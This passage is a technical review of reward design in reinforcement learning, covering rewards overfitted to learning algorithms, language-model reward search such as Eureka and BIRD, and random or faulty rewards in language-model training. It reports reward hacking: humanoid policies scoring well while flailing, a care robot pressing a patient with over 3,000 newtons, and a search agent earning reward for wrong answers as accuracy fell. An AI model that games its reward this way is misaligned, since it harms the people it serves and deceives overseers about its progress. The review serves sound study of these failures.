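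Booth and colleagues are especially concerned about ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see how much it contributes. Suppose an algorithm scores 90 with a reward its inventors tuned for it, and 60 with the same reward after a component is removed. If the reduced algorithm would have scored 85 with a reward tuned for it, the component accounts for only 5 points of the 30-point drop. The other 25 points are lost because the reward was tuned for the full algorithm, but researchers who tested only that reward would attribute all 30 to the component.

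Removing the limit on returns in SimbaV2 hurt pole balancing only when the reward was dense. A paper that tested only one version of the task would have given a misleadingly simple answer about whether the limit is useful.

Training every algorithm directly on the task metric removes the reward tuning but doesn't make the comparison neutral. In Hungry Thirsty, the task metric was the best reward for PPO and A2C but not for DDQN, and it was also one of the nine rewards on which the scores of A2C and DDQN differed most. A sparse reward tests how well an algorithm explores, which is a fair thing to test but may not be what the researchers set out to compare.

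Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards. The first specifies the task, belongs to the environment and is used to score policies. The second is part of the learning algorithm, like the learning rate, and serves only to help the agent learn. Each research group could then train with whatever reward suits its algorithm, and nobody could raise their score by collecting bonuses that aren't part of the task. On Humanoid, a policy that stood still would no longer score 5,000 points.

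With this arrangement the benchmark compares pairs of algorithm and reward, so a group that can try a thousand rewards has an advantage over one that can try ten. Bratman and colleagues call it weak mitigation when a limited agent does better with some other reward than with the designer's own, however long that reward took to find. Strong mitigation requires the agent to do better even when the search for the reward comes out of the same computing budget. They gave agents equal processor time per decision and report that agents that spent part of it improving their reward did better than those that spent all of it on planning. A benchmark could apply the same rule by giving every algorithm the same total budget for tuning its reward and its settings.

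A less demanding check is to run all the algorithms with several valid rewards and see whether their ranking changes. If it does, the result applies to particular combinations of algorithm and reward, and researchers should report it that way.

### When tuning both together is reasonable

A company that trains one robot with one algorithm doesn't need a reward that works for anyone else. Under the definition, D and D₁ are then the same, so the two inequalities contradict each other and the reward can't be overfit. The company has good reason to tune the reward and the algorithm together, since adjusting them in turn can miss the best combination. The best reward at one learning rate may not be the best at another. Booth and colleagues make the same point about automated methods that first search for a reward and then keep it fixed while optimising everything else.

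Even so, the company has to account for everything in D, which includes every site where the robot will work and every random seed for training, as well as the algorithm. In Hungry Thirsty, a reward tuned with food and water in adjacent corners can be invalid when they are in opposite corners, even with the same algorithm. The company should therefore choose its reward by the task metric, using new training runs and sites that were not used for tuning.

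Designers also have to expect the algorithm to change. The bird that couldn't see the worm did best with a reward that weighted novelty nearly seven times as heavily as eating a worm. If the designers later gave it the ability to see worms and plan perfectly but kept that reward, it would mostly wander the corridors, eating whatever worms it came across.

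## Automated search for reward functions

A program can also do the trial and error that most practitioners do by hand. An early program by Singh and colleagues tested all 3,240 of their Hungry Thirsty rewards. Testing every possible reward is impossible when the reward has many continuous weights, so later methods use the results so far to choose which rewards to try next.

### The loop and its objective

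An automated search repeats four steps. It proposes one or more rewards, trains a policy on each with a fixed learning algorithm, scores the policies by the task metric, and uses the scores to propose revised rewards. At the end it usually returns the reward whose policy scored highest. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) writes the aim as

R* = argmax E[F(A(R))],

where the maximum runs over all candidate rewards R. A(R) is the policy that algorithm A learns from R in a given environment, F is the task metric, and the expectation averages over the randomness of training and testing. This is the optimal reward problem in newer notation.

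The objective includes A, so changing the learning rate or network size, which changes A, may also change which reward is best. The formula does not penalise a reward for failing with another algorithm. If one reward scores 0.90 with PPO and 0.10 with SAC, a search that trains with PPO will rank it above a reward that scores 0.85 with both.

The search can only estimate a reward's expected score. It often trains each candidate only once, so it may pick a reward that had a lucky run. If 80 rewards were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, following a normal distribution, the best score would on average be about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. A designer can still use the policy from the lucky run, but should expect a lower score when training again with the same reward.

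### Evolving the weights

*Evolving Rewards to Automate Reinforcement Learning* (Faust, Francis and Mehta, 2019) uses a method called AutoRL, in which a person supplies the terms of the reward and a search chooses their weights. The terms were progress (speed or height), a penalty for effort, a bonus for survival and, in three of the four tasks, a penalty for impacts. Each search trained up to 1,000 agents, 100 at a time. AutoRL chose the first 100 sets of weights at random and the rest using a statistical model of the results so far.

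Faust and colleagues ran separate searches for SAC and PPO on Ant, Walker, Humanoid and Humanoid Standup, where the humanoid has to get up off the floor. They left the algorithms' settings at their defaults. For comparison, they kept the standard reward and used the same amount of training to tune those settings.

With SAC, tuning the reward did better on all four tasks. The gain was largest on Humanoid, where the best agent travelled 489% further. With PPO, it did better only on Walker and Humanoid.

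A sparse metric can hinder the search itself. Few agents in Humanoid Standup ever reached the standing height of about 1.4 metres, but many levelled off at 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75 metres, probably after learning to sit up or kneel. A metric that counted only standing would have given all of these partly successful agents a zero, so Faust and colleagues used the height reached.

The appendix lists the winning weights. The table below gives the weights from the distance and height searches, each divided by that search's weight on progress.

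| Task and algorithm | Effort cost | Impact cost | Survival bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, SAC | 1.09 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Humanoid, PPO | 2.53 | 4.35 | 0.24 |
| Humanoid Standup, SAC | 4.53 | 4.20 | 4.57 |
| Humanoid Standup, PPO | 1.30 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

On Humanoid, the reward found for PPO puts nearly 12 times as much weight on impacts as the reward found for SAC. This difference suggests that the rewards were fitted to their algorithms, but Faust and colleagues list only one winning reward per setting, and a second search with the same algorithm might have found quite different weights. The largest difference in the table, in the survival bonus for Humanoid Standup, is probably the least meaningful. Every episode in the standard version of that task runs its full length, so the bonus doesn't affect which policy is best.

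Training PPO with SAC's reward weights, and SAC with PPO's, would have shown whether the weights were overfitted to each algorithm, but Faust and colleagues didn't do this. The "cross-evaluation" in their appendix swaps the metrics instead, scoring agents tuned for distance or height by the standard return, and agents tuned for the standard return by distance or height.

Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024), in *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, tested more directly whether the best weights depend on an algorithm's settings. They trained PPO on LunarLander, in which a probe has to land quickly, and varied one setting and one reward weight together. They tried 100 values of each and averaged ten runs per combination. The setting and the weight interacted in every pair they tested, though more strongly in some than in others.

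They therefore propose searching over both at once:

(θ*, R*) = argmax E[F(A_θ(R))],

where θ stands for the algorithm's settings. This joint search significantly improved on the baselines in half of their environments and was competitive in the others. But it has even less reason than a search over rewards alone to find one that works with other settings, since it can change the settings to suit the reward.

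### Language models as reward writers

AutoRL can't add a reward term that its designers left out. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) removed this limit by having a language model write the reward as a computer program, and much later work followed its approach.

Eureka gives GPT-4 a description of the task and the source code of the environment, without any reward code. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and PPO trains a policy on each one that runs. Eureka keeps the reward with the best score and sends it back to GPT-4 with a summary of how each reward term and the task metric changed during training. GPT-4 then writes 16 revised versions. Each search has five rounds of 16 rewards, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, so GPT-4 wrote 400 rewards for each task.

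One printed example is a reward for a robot hand that has to turn an object. The first version appears to add the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which would reward the hand for keeping away. A revision replaced this with a term that grows as the fingertip gets closer. Another revision added a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but as printed, the penalty is largest just above the speed limit of 0.5 and is more than 90% smaller at a speed of 1. The search scores only the whole reward, so a term that makes little sense can remain if PPO does well anyway.

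Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, by an average of 52% on a normalised scale. Both sets of rewards were tested using the same PPO settings, which were chosen to suit the human rewards. This put Eureka at a disadvantage, but its search could adapt its rewards to those settings over hundreds of attempts. The result shows that Eureka finds better rewards for PPO with these settings, but not how those rewards would perform with another algorithm.

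Ma and colleagues cite Booth and colleagues' finding that rewards depend on the algorithm as one reason for giving GPT-4 the training summary, which shows how well PPO is optimising each term. When they replaced the summary with the task metric alone, the average score fell by 28.6% on the nine tasks used for this test. Eureka thus does better partly because it is designed to fit the reward to the learner.

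A good score also didn't guarantee the behaviour people wanted. In an experiment by Ma and colleagues, a person watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and described in words what to change. The researchers then showed 20 people videos of the result beside the best runner from the ordinary search. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human comments, although it was a bit slower.

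Later methods mostly change how the search uses earlier results. *RF-Agent* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) arranges the rewards in a tree, where each new reward is a revision of the one above it. It chooses which reward to revise next by combining the scores on that branch, a bonus for rarely tried branches, and the language model's estimate of how promising the reward is. The model may then change a term, adjust weights, borrow from a high-scoring reward elsewhere in the tree, or write a deliberately different reward. The search can therefore return to a reward that Eureka would have discarded.

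*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) has the language model derive the metrics from a written description of the task. The average reward function it produced failed, so users need several runs to find a good one. If the derived metric is wrong, more runs will only find reward functions that score better on the wrong metric.

The learning algorithm has changed much less. *Boosting Universal LLM Reward Design through Heuristic Reward Observation Space Evolution* (2025) searches with PPO at its default settings. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses PPO for both the short runs that test each reward and the final training. *VIRAL* (2025) uses either PPO or DQN, whichever suits the environment better, but it chooses before scoring the search, so the choice doesn't test whether a reward works with both.

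### Six methods with the same learner

Papers on these methods use different language models, tasks and training budgets, which makes their results hard to compare. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and the AI company Anthropic built BIRD, the benchmark introduced in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, to test the methods under equal conditions. They ran six published methods on 21 simulated robot tasks. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search trained 40 policies, in five rounds of eight rewards, except for searches with the CARD method, which trained only four.

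Every method used the same learner on a given task. On 15 of the tasks it was PPO with default settings, and the researchers deliberately kept it weak because a stronger learner solves several of the tasks "under almost any reasonable reward". Some differences between rewards therefore matter only when the learner is weak. In one round of a Eureka search on a button-pressing task, the best of eight rewards led to 89% success and the worst to 0%.

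The methods themselves differed less. REvolve, which keeps several populations of rewards and combines their members, did best on three of the four groups of tasks. RDA, in which a model that can view images judges the trained policy from video frames, beat it on the fourth. No other method consistently beat another. Later rounds brought smaller and smaller improvements. CARD did worse than the rest, but by less than one might expect given that its budget was a tenth of theirs.

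The researchers next tested 30 design choices by switching each on in up to three of the methods, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- showing the language model the last four turns of its conversation;
- summarising the feedback it receives;
- ranking rewards by task success;
- scoring each policy at the point in training where it earned the most under its own reward, instead of at the end.

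Giving the model tips on reward design and showing it the environment's source code were among the choices with small or unclear effects. Even the four successes warrant some caution, because if a choice counted as helpful whenever its 95% confidence interval lay above zero, about one in 30 would pass by luck.

In a separate analysis, the researchers tested whether searching brings a reward closer to the reference reward, which is supplied with each environment and hidden from the language model. They used a distance that ignores scale and potential-based shaping. Two rewards at distance zero have the same optimal policies. On the ten Meta-World tasks, in which a robot arm handles objects, the best rewards from three of the four methods were about 0.2 from the reference, compared with 0.65 for random rewards. Over five rounds, the average distance rose slightly for every method, and rewards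 closer to the reference didn't score noticeably better.

The search therefore improved the policies without bringing the rewards closer to the reference. Later rewards may have been easier for PPO to learn from, which would mean the search had fitted them to the algorithm. The search may also have picked luckier runs, or found rewards that describe the task better than the reference does. Training a second algorithm on the same rewards could help separate these explanations, but BIRD doesn't include that test.

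### Human ratings of high-scoring policies

Two of the researchers rated 257 video clips of trained policies, without knowing which method had produced each policy, to check whether high scores meant good behaviour. They rated how fully each policy completed its task and, on most clips, how natural it looked, meaning how closely it matched the way they expected the task to be done.

| Group of tasks | Clips | Correlation of completion ratings with benchmark score |
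|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (robot arm) | 79 | 0.78 |
| MuJoCo (simple bodies) | 41 | 0.57 |
| Assistax (care robots) | 70 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 0.26 |

Some of the disagreement arises because viewers can't tell from the videos how hard a robot is pressing. In one Assistax task, a robot meant to scratch an itch earned at least 75% of the reference reward while at one point pressing on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

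On HumanoidBench, the reference reward itself was flawed. Nine of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Many of the policies flailed wildly. To test whether the learning algorithm was the cause, the researchers wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped along facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned about as much as the learned policies. The walking reward multiplies terms for an upright posture, a forward speed near one metre per second and low effort, and a humanoid can evidently satisfy these terms well enough without walking.

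There were only two raters, and they were not impartial because both had worked on the benchmark. Their naturalness ratings agreed only moderately across all the tasks, with a correlation of 0.54. On HumanoidBench, however, 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings were the lowest possible, and the raters were highly confident in all 73.

Most of the methods chose their HumanoidBench rewards by how much reference reward the trained policies earned, so a more thorough search would be more likely to find behaviour that earns a high reference reward. RDA instead uses a model's judgement of the video, but this judgement is least reliable when the search has to choose between good policies. On high-scoring policies, the model's ratings were off by an average of about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters.

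### Moving a machine-written reward to another algorithm

Researchers have rarely taken a reward found by searching with one algorithm and used it to train another. *LLM-Empowered State Representation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing this for rewards written by a language model. GPT-4 wrote two pieces of code for each task. One computed extra inputs for the agent's networks, such as the distance to a target, and the other used those inputs to compute a bonus added to the ordinary reward. Wang and colleagues ran the search with TD3, a successor to DDPG, then used the winning code with PPO and SAC without searching again.

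The table shows success rates in per cent. The maze column averages three mazes.

| Algorithm and code | Pushing | Maze | Door | Hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 alone | 7 | 0 | 53 | 28 |
| TD3 with new inputs | 78 | 0 | 46 | 22 |
| TD3 with new reward | 6 | 9 | 63 | 29 |
| TD3 with both | 91 | 11 | 88 | 53 |
| PPO alone | 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| PPO with both | 81 | 12 | 95 | 1 |
| SAC alone | 6 | 1 | 76 | 75 |
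| SAC with both | 59 | 12 | 96 | 89 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the code works with other algorithms, and it helped in every case except PPO on the hammer task. But they transferred the inputs along with the reward, and the TD3 results on the pushing task suggest that nearly all of the improvement there came from the inputs. The mazes are better evidence about the reward, since TD3 never succeeded there without it. PPO and SAC gained as much as TD3 in the mazes, although all three algorithms still failed about seven times out of eight.

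Even this result doesn't rule out overfitting, which has to be judged by comparing rewards. Wang and colleagues showed that PPO and SAC usually performed better with the code found using TD3 than without it. They didn't search with PPO or SAC, so another reward may suit those algorithms much better.

They also ran Eureka's search with TD3 in place of PPO. On five MuJoCo tasks, agents trained with its rewards scored 2% lower on average than agents trained with the standard rewards, ranging from 27% lower on Ant to 16% higher on Swimmer. The tasks and metrics also differed from those in the original Eureka experiments, so the change of algorithm may not explain the weaker result.

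Somewhat more encouraging evidence comes from a reward that isn't readable code. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to produce the rewards. They calculated how a small change in the network would alter the agent's learning, and therefore the task reward it collected over its whole lifetime. Each lifetime began with a new random policy, so the network couldn't adapt to one starting point. They report that the rewards worked with different kinds of agents and learning algorithms, though their experiments used small gridworlds.

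Rewards inferred from demonstrations may depend on the algorithm used to infer them. In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), rewards inferred with SAC worked badly for both SAC and PPO, but the environment also changed between inference and testing.

No published experiment seems to have taken reward code written by a language model and changed only the algorithm trained on it. The data would be easy to collect, because every search produces a list of scored rewards, typically 40 in BIRD's case. Retraining all 40 with SAC would show whether the ranking found with PPO holds up, and repeating the PPO training would show how much the ranking changes by chance. A designer who wanted a reward that works with several algorithms could include them all in the search and choose R to maximise the average of F(A(R)) over those algorithms. With three algorithms,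 each candidate would need three training runs instead of one.

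## Random and faulty rewards in language-model training

Many language models go through reinforcement learning after they have learned to predict text. For mathematics, a program often computes the reward by comparing the final answer with a reference answer, giving 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Such a reward is almost the same as the task metric and has no weights to tune, so it ought to avoid most of the problems described so far. But experiments with deliberately useless rewards have shown how hard it is to tell whether a model improved because of its reward.

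### How GRPO updates a model

Here the language model is the policy. Its actions are tokens (words or parts of words), the state is the text so far, and the reward comes after the last token. Most of the experiments below use GRPO, group relative policy optimisation, a variant of PPO that needs no critic. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, often 16, and each answer i gets a reward rᵢ. GRPO then compares that reward with the rest of the group:

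Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

This number is the answer's advantage. If 4 of 16 answers are correct, each correct one has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, it gets 3.87. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* that a correct answer gets this large boost whether it came from sound reasoning or a lucky guess. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from that question. The normalisation also cancels the effect of rescaling the rewards, and such rescaling caused much trouble in control tasks.

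GRPO then uses the advantage as PPO does, to raise or lower the probability of the answer's tokens. It usually splits a large batch of answers into smaller ones and makes an update with each, so by the later updates the model is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. To limit this drift, GRPO maximises the following quantity for each token:

min(wA, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A).

Here w is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and "clip" replaces any w outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearer limit. With ε at 0.2, a common setting, the update stops raising the probability of a token in a good answer once it reaches 1.2 times its original value, because raising it further doesn't improve the objective. For a token in a bad answer, the update stops lowering the probability once it falls to 0.8 times its original value.

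### What a random reward should do

If a coin toss replaces the checking program, each answer has an expected advantage of zero, because the advantages in a group always add up to zero and every answer has the same chance of being rewarded. Without clipping, each token's contribution to the update is proportional to wA, the probability ratio times the advantage. If GRPO uses each answer for only one update, w can't depend on that answer's own coin toss, so the expected contribution is also zero. Individual updates still change the model, but in random directions.

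A formula for unreliable checkers gives the same result. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, write ρ⁺ for the rate at which a checker accepts wrong answers and ρ⁻ for the rate at which it rejects correct ones. If these errors are otherwise random, they shrink the learning signal by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

Grading by a fair coin flip accepts half of the wrong answers and rejects half of the correct ones, so J = 0. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with PPO and flipped the rewards on some of the questions. With 40% flipped, J is 0.2, but the model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, compared to 75.9% with clean rewards. With 50% flipped, it learned nothing, as the formula predicts.

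Clipping can break this symmetry because its limits are proportional to a token's old probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 has a ceiling of 0.012, while a token with a probability of 0.9 has a ceiling of 1.08, which it can never reach.

Suppose earlier updates have raised the rare token to 0.013, so that w = 1.3, and its answer now draws an advantage of either +1 or −1. Without clipping, the possible pushes are +1.3 and −1.3, which average to zero. Clipping removes only the upward push, so the average becomes −0.65. The common token's upward pushes are never clipped, because its ratio can't exceed 1/0.9, or 1.11. Its probability can fall below its floor of 0.72, though, and there clipping removes only the downward pushes. Clipping therefore pushes rare tokens back from both sides but common tokens only from below. Over many updates, random rewards could make the model write more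 of what it already tended to write.

### Random rewards on MATH-500

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialised mathematics model, with GRPO and five rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 49.4% as follows.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
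| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards also worked when each answer had a 70%, 30% or 0.1% chance of a reward, although the speed of learning varied. Only a probability of zero had no effect, because every answer in a group then received the same reward.

The gain from rewarding wrong answers has two plausible explanations, neither of which applies to the coin toss. Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers that the model itself often gave, and they suggest that many were close to the right one, so the reasoning behind them was mostly sound. To earn the reward, the model also had to state an answer clearly enough for the program to find it.

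Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or nothing from random rewards, and some got worse. Correct rewards did help OLMo2, so the training procedure itself worked.

Shao and colleagues trace much of the difference to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code. Before this training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and predicted the output, since it couldn't run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without it. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) With random rewards, the share of answers containing code eventually reached 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised the score to about 59.5%, an increase roughly half the size of the observed gain.

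Two further tests support this explanation. Making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain from that reward disappeared. Rewarding wrong answers still improved the MATH-500 score under the same restriction, so code can't be the only useful habit that training brought out.

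To find out why random rewards would favour code, Shao and colleagues turned clipping off in three ways, including changing the batch sizes so that the clipping limits never applied. Random rewards then produced no reliable gain over 650 steps, though the runs varied a lot and some did improve. In 2025 they left the exact mechanism to future work, but in a February 2026 revision they present clipping as the explanation.

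### A low starting score and a leaked test

Some of the gain may come from how the untrained model was measured. Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review on the chip company's research blog, notes a dispute over whether the starting score should be 49.4% or 64.3%. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make this kind of complaint about several papers on RLVR, and argue that training should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. If the true starting score is 64.3%, random rewards added about 6.5 points and correct rewards about 14, so random rewards produced less than half the gain. These differences are rough because they mix scores from different prompts, but 64.3% is almost the same as the model's score when it had to begin with the sentence about Python.

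Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found a more serious problem with the test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B had evidently seen much of MATH-500 during its original training. Given the first 60% of each problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6% without seeing the rest. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Qwen completed none of the problems from LiveMathBench, a newer test.

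The gains were also smaller on newer problems. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, Shao and colleagues report a gain of 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On AIME 2025, which took place after the model's training data ended, the incorrect and uninformative rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points. Wu and colleagues found that when Qwen was given the first 60% of each problem's text, it could complete 20% of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 ones.

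Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems at random, which no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on them. Correct rewards improved the model steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined its arithmetic. They conclude that random rewards help the model retrieve memorised answers and don't improve its reasoning. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) likewise argues that such training switches Qwen2.5 from general reasoning to recalling memorised answers.

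The evidence for leakage is very strong, but the arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that leakage caused the gains. Novelty is not the only difference between long random calculations and competition problems. A habit such as writing code might help with one but not the other, and a model that usually gets the calculations wrong has fewer good habits for random rewards to strengthen.

### Gains without clipping, and on other models

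Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards and settings from the original experiment, and got nearly the opposite result. Runs without clipping often improved, while runs with clipping sometimes got worse. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the part that clipping changes, and conclude that clipping can't carry a useful signal.

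That calculation isn't decisive. With random rewards, the ordinary part of each update has no preferred direction, so its total over n updates grows only in proportion to √n, while a steady bias grows in proportion to n. If clipping always pushed the same way, a bias 17 times smaller than the ordinary part would match it after about 17², or 290, updates. The training runs are stronger evidence, although both research groups found that results varied from run to run.

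Chen and colleagues also got gains outside the Qwen family, using a version of Llama that had learned to reason from a stronger model's worked solutions. With random rewards and no clipping, its score on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before training broke down around step 150. It also improved with clipping. A smaller Qwen model gained less, though it may also have seen the test, so leakage alone isn't enough to produce the effect. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the Llama model's predecessors had also seen MATH-500, so leakage could still be necessary.

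Their own explanation is that strong models benefit and weak ones don't. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems, its score wandered without improving, while stronger models gained on the same problems. They support this with a calculation. If n of the G answers in a group are correct, ideal rewards would give those answers a total advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, of n(G − n)/G. Random rewards reduce this by an average of

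n(G − n)/G.

For a group of 16, the average loss is 4 when 8 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so random rewards do less damage to a model that is nearly always right. But the loss equals the entire ideal advantage, so on average the correct answers receive no net reinforcement. The calculation can explain why strong models are steadier under random rewards, but not why they improve.

### The dispute in late 2026

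Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested these explanations on OLMo-2, whose developers publish copies of the model from many points in its original training. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, so test leakage couldn't explain the results. They took one copy from the end of the main training stage and another from slightly later, after the developers had begun adding more specialised data. Each copy wrote a set of answers, which the researchers gave random rewards. They then trained both copies on each set, using the same rewards for both, and repeated each combination of copy and answer set 16 times.

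| Who wrote the answers | Mean gain of earlier copy | Mean gain of later copy |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier copy | 0.6 | 4.5 |
| Later copy | 2.9 | 13.7 |

The later copy gained more even though the same answers had earned the same rewards, so the quality of the answers can't fully explain the difference. However, results varied widely between runs. In one run with the earlier copy's answers, the later copy rose from 13.5% to 80%. Without that run, the mean gain falls from 4.5 points to about 0.4. A model that starts at 13.5% can lose at most 13.5 points but can gain up to 86.5, so even random changes might raise the average.

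In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When the instruction to solve a maths problem stayed in the prompt, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt was random, no run exceeded 23%. Neither kind of prompt contained arithmetic, and the rewards contained no information, so training must have strengthened something the model could already do.

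Mao and colleagues use "reachability" to mean the performance that further training can bring out of a model, and they propose measuring it with random rewards. The concept is more useful for describing which models improve than for explaining how they improve. In a survey of work up to September 2026, Gupta and Joshi still consider the mechanism an open question because the experiments differ in their prompts, models and use of clipping.

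The rival explanations all attribute the improvement to something other than the reward. A score can rise because the algorithm favours what a model already does, because the model has a skill it seldom uses, or because the test questions were in its training data. For a language model, the learning context therefore has to include the pretrained model as well as the algorithm and its settings. Shao and colleagues retested two published training methods that used little or no labelled data, and found that both worked on Qwen models but often failed on others. Researchers proposing a new reward should train on several model families and compare the result with a random reward, but this is not yet common practice. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

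### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

When the reward is a coin toss, its average stays at 0.5 whatever the model does. The model therefore can't hack it, and any improvement in test score comes without a rise in reward. In ordinary misspecification, the reward rises without a matching improvement in test score, because it contains information, some of it wrong, that the model learns to use.

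Rewarding the word "python" helped in one experiment and hurt in another. Shao and colleagues rewarded any answer containing the word, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500 because the code it wrote usually helped. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. Gupta and Joshi conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas errors that a model can learn to trigger may stop learning or ruin the model, even if they are rare at first.

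Rewards with several terms offer more ways to go wrong. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a model with four billion parameters to answer questions by searching for information. Its reward was a weighted sum of five terms:

- a score for how far the answer overlapped with the reference answer;
- a score for how well the retrieved text supported the answer;
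- a penalty for each search;
- a penalty for repeating a search;
- a penalty for badly formed commands.

At step 500, the agent's answers matched the reference exactly 26.8% of the time, averaged over several tests. By step 1,000, the reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The retrieved text supported about 88% of the answers, and the agent made about one search per question. Many of the questions needed two or more searches, so the agent was getting reward for wrong answers that used few searches and were well supported by the retrieved text. Training collapsed around step 1,302 as the outputs grew too long. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

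These are one engineer's training runs, not a controlled study, and Verma's explanation doesn't entirely fit them. The text describes an agent that learned to search a lot, but the figure given is one search per question. Still, the formula has a clear central fault. Four of its five terms count in full whether or not the answer is right, so the agent can raise its total by improving those four and neglecting the first.

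Dropping the four extra terms didn't work either. With only the score for overlap, the agent made many pointless searches and training collapsed by about step 600. Verma instead multiplied the extra terms by a factor that depends on the overlap score F:

reward = F + F σ(F) × (the other four terms),

where σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ). For a completely wrong answer the factor is zero, and for a perfect one it is 0.73. Verma reports that the agent then stopped gaining reward by getting worse. But the factor cancels penalties as well as bonuses, so an agent that is going to answer wrongly can now search as often as it likes at no cost. If nearly all its answers are wrong, as they may be early in training on a hard task, the extra terms have almost no effect.

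## Checking, reinterpreting and repairing a written reward

Verma found the fault in the search agent's reward only after training had gone wrong. Discarding a faulty reward and starting again would often be wasteful, because much of it is usually correct. For example, most of the invalid rewards that experts wrote for Hungry Thirsty failed only in the harder layouts. A designer can keep such a reward but rely on it less.

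### Comparing rankings before training

Knox and colleagues checked the driving rewards by comparing a crash with staying parked. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, extends this check to many pairs of trajectories and turns the result into a score. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, describe how it works. A person says which trajectory in each pair is better, and the designer calculates which has the higher return. If the two agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, then

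TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)),

where X₀ counts the pairs that tie only under the reward and Y₀ those that tie only in the person's judgement. This is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties, so it too runs from −1 to 1. It needs neither a trained agent nor a known true reward.

Suppose the CARLA driving reward is applied to a 1 km route, and a person sees no difference between stopping safely halfway and never setting out.

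| Trajectory | Person's ranking | Return | Return if a crash costs 600 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | Best | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops safely halfway | Joint second | 500 | 500 |
| Stays parked | Joint second | 0 | 0 |
| Crashes halfway | Worst | 501 | −99 |

Four trajectories make six pairs. The original reward ranks the three pairs that include arriving the same way the person does. It ranks two pairs the opposite way, putting the crash above both the safe stop and the parked car. In the last pair, it gives different returns to the safe stop and the parked car, which the person ranks equally. The TAC is therefore (3 − 2)/√(5 × 6), or 0.18. With the larger crash penalty it rises to 5/√30, or 0.91, and only a reward that gave the tied pair equal returns could score higher.

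The reward would still be dangerous, because a car that crashed on ten trips out of eleven would have a slightly higher expected return than one that stayed parked. Ranking the four trajectories can't show how much risk the reward allows, because the outcome of each is certain. The crash-rate test that Knox and colleagues used would show it.

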